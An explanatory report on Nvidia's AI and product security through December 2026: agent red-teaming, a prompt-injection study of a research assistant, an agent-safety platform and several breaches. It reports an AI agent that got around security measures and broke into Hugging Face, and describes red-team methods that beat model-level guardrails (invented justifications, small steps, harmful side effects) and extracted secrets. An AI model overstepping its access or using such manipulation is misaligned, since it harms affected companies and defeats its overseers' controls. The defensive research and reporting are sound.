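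Many agents could also run arbitrary commands, which the team considers the most serious risk in an agent that an attacker can reach. It recommends leaving out command-line tools where possible and isolating them otherwise. The other two failures were unrestricted outbound connections and secrets stored where the agent could read them. The remedies are to block connections by default and to keep secrets in a separate manager that issues short-lived credentials with limited permissions.

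Network limits made the testers' work slower and less reliable because they had to do everything through the agent. But they could often still persuade the agent to reveal secrets in the chat, so limiting network access is not enough if the agent can read a password and repeat it to the user.

Developers had most often tried to protect their agents by telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge its inputs or outputs. The team reliably got past these defences by inventing a legitimate reason for a request, moving toward a forbidden goal in small steps, or asking for a routine task with a harmful side effect. Newer models were harder to manipulate, but the team thought that nearly all of them could still be manipulated with enough time and skill. The team therefore wants the main controls to be outside the model and follow fixed rules.

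The team did not say how many agents it tested or how many had each flaw. Most of the agents were connected to chat programs, so the order of the problems may differ for other kinds.

### The study of Nvidia's research assistant

Another group at Nvidia worked with the AI security company Lakera to measure how attacks move through an agent. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested the AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes a report. They used Harang and Sablotny's autonomy scale as a guide and thanked Harang, Lynch and Rohrer as reviewers, but did not present the study as the AI Red Team's work.

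The assistant summarizes its sources, refines the summary and then writes the final report. The researchers inserted attacks into either the user's request or the search results, and measured the effect at all three steps. Placing hostile text directly in the search results let them test the later steps without first getting a search engine to find a poisoned document. The scores therefore don't measure how likely hostile text is to reach the assistant.

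In the security experiment, the researchers wrote 22 scenarios, ranging from false financial figures to phishing links. Some scenarios used medical papers on cystic fibrosis, and others used financial reports. The researchers paired each scenario with 21 attacks and ran each combination five times, for 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements. Each measurement was a score from 0 to 1, usually from an LLM judge.

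| Source of the attack | Average risk at first summary | Average risk in final report |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Repeated rewriting seems to have removed much of the hostile material that came from outside, but it did not protect against a harmful request from the user. Ghosh and colleagues say the two later steps cut the risk from search results by 68% and 65%. Those figures do not fit the scores as reductions, but they do fit if 68% of the risk remained after one step and 65% of that remained after the next.

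Rare failures are also easy to miss in an average, and they matter because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. In 19 of the 22 scenarios, at least one attack succeeded. In a few scenarios where the assistant was consistently vulnerable, the researchers then added a rule telling it not to include unrelated links or text. Average risk fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded fully in each of them.

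A separate experiment tested requests for harmful content, such as hate speech or criminal planning, disguised as scientific research topics. The researchers made 200 attacks in each of 11 categories and compared the ordinary assistant with one that had extra prompt rules and a small guard model. With these defences, successful attacks fell from 24.0% to 3.7% of the 2,200 runs. The defences also reduced the number of steps each attack affected. Private information and unauthorized advice were among the categories that still needed more protection.

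The public dataset contains 10,796 recorded runs:

| Type of run | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Security attacks | 2,596 | 2,600 |
| Content-safety attacks | 2,200 | 2,200 |

The remaining 1,200 are 800 additional attacks and 400 harmless runs.

The judges add some uncertainty. In the security experiment, the judge gave the same score as a person on 76.8% of 99 sampled outputs, and was within half a point on 98%. In the content experiment, the three models considered as judges agreed 66% of the time. A fall from 24.0% to 3.7% is large enough that the defences probably helped, but the exact rates are less certain.

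Ghosh and colleagues call the security results early and specific to this assistant. They did not test tool misuse, manipulation over several turns or accidental failures, and they did not measure whether the security rule made the assistant less useful. For the content experiment, they report little loss in task completion and acceptable delays but give no figures. The assistant's steps follow a fixed order and its search tools can only read, so the results provide little evidence about a Level 3 agent that can change files or spend money.

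### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got around security measures and broke into Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026). Nvidia launched the alliance on July 27 to develop and share open security tools, and cited the aftermath of the breach as a reason for it. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools could not tell defenders from attackers and blocked Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

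Nvidia contributed models, data and NOOA, a research framework meant to make agents easier to test, trace and audit. It also urged governments to treat open models as defensive assets. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders may need a model they control. It does not show whether open models make everyone safer, since attackers can also download them and remove their safeguards. Nvidia acknowledges that risk but argues that closed models have similar ones. Nvidia has a commercial interest in defending open models because it releases them.

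The alliance began with more than 35 companies, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, and by October Nvidia listed more than 100 partners. They included Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Futurum Group thought the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic was in tension with the argument that openness is safer.

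The alliance lacks several leading developers of closed models, including the one whose agent carried out the breach. Companies outside the alliance may still support open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a separate industry letter supporting them, while Anthropic did not. Futurum Group counts OpenAI as absent from the letter too, perhaps because OpenAI signed a little later than the first companies.

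### The Open Agent Safety Platform

On September 28, 2026, Nvidia announced a platform for controlling agents as they run. One part, OpenShell, had been available since March. Nvidia describes it as software that keeps each agent in a sandbox and denies access unless a policy allows it. A supervisor outside the agent's workspace checks outgoing requests and keeps real passwords out of the agent's reach. Another component uses formal logic to check whether a policy allows more than its operator intended, but this check cannot stop an agent from misusing a permission it legitimately has.

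The other part, Sentry, is a watchdog that runs on separate hardware, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026) reports that Sentry can isolate a suspicious agent within milliseconds. The separation matters because an agent that escapes its sandbox might also switch off a monitor on the same machine. The design includes Nvidia's BlueField-4 hardware, so Nvidia stands to gain if customers adopt it.

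Nvidia says the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and both TechSpot and Kobie (2026), in *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, repeated the claim in their headlines. The claim is plausible because blocking unapproved connections can stop an agent from reaching another company's systems. But OpenAI would have had to run the agent on the platform with a suitable policy, and the agent had already got around other security measures. No independent test of the claim has appeared.

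The nearest outside assessment came in March, before the breach. In *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, industry analyst Ashley (2026) observed that OpenShell enforces limits from outside the agent instead of relying on the agent to follow them, and questioned whether companies wanted the heavy infrastructure that came with it. The assessment supports the approach, but it is not evidence about a particular attack.

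No public source shows that the AI Red Team shaped the alliance or the platform. In its July advice, the team recommends OpenShell as one possible sandbox, alongside Docker and virtual machines, but does not claim to have helped build it. In August, Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* credited the company's "AI safety and security teams", which could include the red team, with advice that drew on work with OpenShell. OpenShell follows several of the team's principles, such as blocking access by default and hiding passwords from the agent, but these are common security practices that Nvidia's engineers could have adopted without the team's help.

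## Security chiefs, product flaws and breaches, 2022 to December 2026

The AI Red Team works within a larger security organization that David Reber led as CSO and head of product security. According to Begeek's *Nvidia : le trou noir de la sécurité interne* (2026), Reber spent seven years at Nvidia, four of them as CSO, so he probably became CSO in 2022. He had previously spent over a decade as a senior staff officer in the US intelligence community, according to CXOTalk's *David Reber, NVIDIA*. He then ran security for Frame, a cloud desktop service, and for the government cloud services of Nutanix, which had bought Frame. His background included offensive security research and defence against insider threats.

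### How Reber organized security

Nvidia makes chips, writes software and runs cloud services. Each uses different build systems, so no single security product suits all its developers, as Reber explained in CXOTalk's *Cybersecurity Strategy and AI in 2023*. A central team therefore provided common tools, such as scanners for code and malware. Other security experts worked inside the business units, reported to engineering managers and helped developers with their products. Nvidia called the whole group its "virtual security team", and its members shared lessons across units.

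Security staff worked on each product from its definition until its retirement. Reber wanted them to be able to write code. He also wanted them to look for some part of each request that they could approve, because employees who have a bad experience with security start using unapproved tools. He did not discuss the risk that a security expert who reports to an engineering manager may find it hard to delay that manager's product.

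Reber thought AI made it harder to keep experimental systems apart from those that serve customers, as software companies usually do. Data scientists need room to experiment, but once their model goes into a product, the environment in which they trained it becomes part of the production system. The AI Red Team's work on Jupyter dealt with the same problem. Reber assumed that attackers would get in somewhere, and he wanted to limit how far they could go and force them to make enough noise for defenders to notice.

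He also promoted AI as a tool for defenders. Nvidia's systems produced far more alerts than people could read, and AI could pick out the few that mattered. A company with hundreds of missing patches could use it to find the three flaws that attackers were most likely to exploit on its own network. Privacy laws often prevent a company from collecting all its logs in one country, so Reber wanted to analyse them where they were and share the results. He also saw AI helping attackers, who could now write convincing, personalized phishing emails in bulk.

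Nvidia's page *David Reber Jr* lists later articles in which he extended the case to generative AI and then to agents. By the time of eWeek's *NVIDIA CSO David Reber on AI and Cybersecurity*, he was describing the field as "AI vs. AI". Nvidia sells the hardware for this contest, so the argument also served its business. But Reber did not expect AI to replace ordinary security controls. He told CXOTalk that most major breaches are unsophisticated and begin when someone clicks a bad link or approves a login request they should have refused.

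### The teams around the AI Red Team

Nvidia's Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) handles flaws in products that customers already use. It receives reports, works with engineers on a fix and publishes bulletins so customers know what to update.

The Offensive Security Research team attacks hardware and firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device. At DEF CON in 2023, Nvidia's Alex Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki presented flaws in baseboard management controllers, small computers that let administrators manage a server remotely. An attacker who controls one can work beneath the server's operating system, where most security software can't detect them. The AI Red Team wants the operating system to enforce an AI agent's sandbox, but that protection fails if an attacker controls the machine beneath the operating system.

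Other executives handle the security of the company itself. SC Media's undated profile *Jason Recla* describes him as responsible for Nvidia's global information security program, including security operations and incident response. Julien Soriano, the deputy chief information security officer, oversees the adoption of AI-based defences, according to Google Cloud's *Julien Soriano*. Mark Weatherford, who heads cybersecurity policy and strategy, was previously a US deputy under secretary for cybersecurity, according to Stanford CISAC's *Mark Weatherford*.

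Nvidia also uses outside testers through Intigriti, a company that connects businesses with security researchers. Intigriti announced that it would start several testing programs with Nvidia over six months, including a private bug bounty that rewards invited researchers for finding flaws. Nvidia also has a disclosure program for reporting flaws. Intigriti's published rules require a report to describe a new flaw, show that it affects the latest public version and give Nvidia's engineers clear instructions for reproducing it. The researcher should also explain how an attack could harm the product's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

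These rules suit conventional software better than they suit AI models. Someone who gets a model to produce offensive text may have found a serious content problem without affecting any of those three properties.

Outside researchers have found many conventional flaws. Nvidia names them in a public list that matches each finder to a CVE. Dan Aridor is credited with at least seven entries from 2025 and 2026. Several others work for Tencent, a Chinese technology company, so Chinese researchers have kept helping to fix Nvidia's products during a political dispute over its chips.

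### How Nvidia fixed the Triton flaws

Triton Inference Server is Nvidia's open-source software for running AI models and answering requests to them. In 2025, Ronen Shustin and Nir Ohfeld, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, found a chain of flaws in it. According to The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Triton Bugs Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code and Hijack AI Servers* (2025), an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server might take complete control of it without logging in.

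The flaws were in the part of Triton that runs models written in Python. Triton kept some of this part's data in a private area of memory, but an error message could disclose the area's internal name. Another feature let users share memory with the server but did not check whether the name they supplied belonged to Triton itself. An attacker could combine the two flaws to read and change private data, and then run code on the server. The attacker could then steal the models, read users' requests or alter the answers.

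Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and Nvidia acknowledged it the next day. On August 4, Nvidia released a corrected version, 25.07, and published three CVE entries. The most serious had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Wiz published its findings the same day, so customers could install the fix as soon as they learned of the problem. Customers who did not update their servers remained exposed to a flaw that was now public.

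The process took less than 12 weeks and fitted the CVE system well, because the fault affected specific versions and a patch removed it. Triton is the kind of framework to which Nvidia thinks CVE entries should apply. The case also supports the AI Red Team's advice to avoid revealing details in error messages, because the attack began with one such message.

### The dispute over backdoors in chips

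The day after the Triton fix, Reber published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* on Nvidia's blog. A backdoor is a hidden way past a system's normal access controls, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. Preston reported in *Nvidia rejects possibility of AI chip backdoor* that some US lawmakers wanted controls in exported AI chips, while Chinese officials alleged that Nvidia's chips already contained backdoors. Reber denied that the chips had backdoors and argued that they never should.

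Reber's main argument was that nobody can limit a backdoor to the right people. Any criminal or hostile state that discovers a government's backdoor or steals its key can use it too. Nvidia's processors run in hospitals, financial firms and research laboratories, so one stolen key could affect many of them at once. Reber cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have had access to the keys, but researchers found flaws in the design and the plan failed. Reber thought companies should remove vulnerabilities when they find them, as they had with other processors, and not create new ones on purpose.

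Supporters of chip controls are concerned about smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but officials have few ways to learn where a chip goes after it leaves the factory, and smugglers can resell it through companies in other countries. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of restricted chips. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

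A location check does not need a secret entrance. In one design, a server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs the number with its own cryptographic key and returns it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in China could not pass that test with a server in Singapore. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip or leave the chip where it was supposed to be.

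Reber's argument is therefore much stronger against kill switches than against location checks. A location check shows an inspector roughly where a chip is but gives nobody power over it. A kill switch could disable a smuggled chip, but an error or a stolen key could also disable thousands of lawfully owned ones. Reber similarly did not object to software like a phone's "find my phone" feature if the owner controlled it, but he opposed controls built into the hardware that the owner could not refuse.

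Nvidia also had a commercial reason to resist, since foreign customers might avoid chips that the US government could track or disable. The Chinese allegations showed that suspicion alone could threaten sales.

### Breaches and ransomware claims

Four incidents tested Nvidia's own defences between 2022 and 2026. Nvidia has confirmed much less than the attackers allege. As of December 6, 2026, the position was as follows:

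| Incident | What Nvidia has confirmed | What the attackers allege |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion of February 2022 | An intruder took employee credentials and some company information | They took 1 terabyte of data |
| Brev, October 2026 | Unauthorized activity may have exposed customers' information, including login keys | No known public claim |
| The Gentlemen, November 2026 | An investigation into a possible breach at another company | They infiltrated Nvidia and hold sensitive data |
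| INC Ransom, December 2026 | Nothing | They hold about 650 gigabytes of Nvidia files |

Lapsus$, the group behind the 2022 attack, threatened to publish a way around the limits Nvidia had placed on cryptocurrency mining with its gaming cards, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA hackers threaten to leak data*. TweakTown also reported the group's claim that Nvidia had hacked it in return and encrypted its copy of the data, which Nvidia did not confirm. On March 1, Nvidia acknowledged the theft and said the intruder had begun to leak the material.

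The leak included two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software. Criminals soon used them to sign malware so that it looked like Nvidia's own drivers, and Windows could still accept it. Signed AI models carry the same risk, because a signature is reliable only while the developer keeps the signing key secret.

Brev is a platform where developers set up and use cloud computers with Nvidia processors. Nvidia notified affected customers of unauthorized activity that took place between October 4 and October 20, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. The exposed information may have included SSH keys, which are cryptographic credentials for accessing remote computers. Nvidia replaced the keys and found no evidence that anyone had misused them. This is the clearest recent case of an intrusion into an Nvidia service, though the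 possible exposure of keys does not prove that an intruder entered a customer's machine. In July, the AI Red Team had recommended short-lived credentials, which limit the damage from this kind of exposure.

The other two cases rest mainly on criminals' statements. Ransomware groups often post a victim's name on a "leak site" and threaten to publish stolen files unless the victim pays. They have reason to exaggerate, since a famous name attracts attention and puts pressure on the victim. Velasco (2026), in *Hackers Give NVIDIA Until November 28 As Ransomware Gang Threatens Data Leak*, reported such a threat from The Gentlemen on November 19. Nvidia replied that it had found no sign of an attack on its own systems (Ferris, 2026, *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim*). By November 23 it had confirmed that it was investigating a possible breach at a third party (Fadilpašić, 2026,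 *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach*). What The Gentlemen did after the November 28 deadline remains unclear.

On December 3, INC Ransom claimed to have stolen 650 GB of data from Nvidia. Naprys (2026), in *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom*, reported that the data allegedly included engineering files and executives' contact details. The group also claims to have firmware, plans for Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform and material on joint projects with Oracle and Meta, according to InternetUA's *Хакери заявили про крадіжку 650 ГБ даних NVIDIA* (2026). The group says its attack was unrelated to the earlier incidents. It gave Nvidia 21 days to respond, until December 24.

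INC Ransom published 25 images as evidence, some marked "NVIDIA Confidential". A Cybernews researcher examined the material and found documents about hardware and manufacturing, with mentions of the supplier Ingrasys. The mentions of Ingrasys would fit a theft from a supplier, but Nvidia's own files would also mention its suppliers. EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026) noted that nobody had independently confirmed where the files came from or whether they were authentic. Nvidia had not confirmed a breach as of December 6 (Faisal, *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data*, 2026).

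If the files are real, they could help criminals attack suppliers, make counterfeit products or write convincing phishing messages to employees named in the files. Firmware and debugging material could also help attackers look for the kinds of flaws that the Offensive Security Research team tries to find first. None of the four incidents is known to have begun with an attack on an AI model, so they provide little evidence of how well the AI Red Team does its job.

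### A new security chief and a new reporting line

Reber announced his departure on LinkedIn in August 2026, citing family and health. Begeek saw no reason to dispute his account. His successor, Saša Zdjelar, had spent 17 years at the oil company ExxonMobil, a year at the software company Salesforce and several years at ReversingLabs, which checks software for malicious code and tampering. ReversingLabs' work is closely related to the AI Red Team's concern with model files that run hidden code. Reber had also headed product security, and it is unclear whether Zdjelar also took over that role.

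Nvidia changed the CSO's position again three months later, during an argument about export controls. US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Constantin (2026) reported that three House committee chairs had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a closed briefing about Megaspeed.

In November, Nvidia's board set up a standing committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and the risks of global trade. On November 30, Nvidia announced that the CSO would report directly to Huang. It also created two other senior posts. A chief compliance officer will oversee compliance across the business and report to both Huang and the board. Nvidia was still looking outside the company for someone to fill that post. A vice president for global intelligence will report to Huang and lead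 a new national security team of people who have worked in government. The team will deal with the US intelligence agencies.

The direct line should make it easier for the CSO to raise a problem that a business unit would prefer to ignore, but it also makes the job more dependent on one person. That dependence is a greater concern for the compliance officer, who may have to question the chief executive's decisions. Nvidia had first intended that officer to answer to a board committee, according to *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* (Bonifacic, 2026). The final arrangement keeps a link to the board but gives Huang a larger role in supervising the work.

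The November announcement also changed Nvidia's position on tracking chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers verify the identity and location of their processors for audits by the US agency that enforces export controls. The company introduced it in 2025 as an optional service, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia will require it for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. The company will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

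Fleet Intelligence reports on a chip and is not a kill switch, so the new rule is consistent with Reber's main objection. The rule fits less well with his distinction between software that owners choose and controls imposed on them, because these cloud companies will no longer have a choice.
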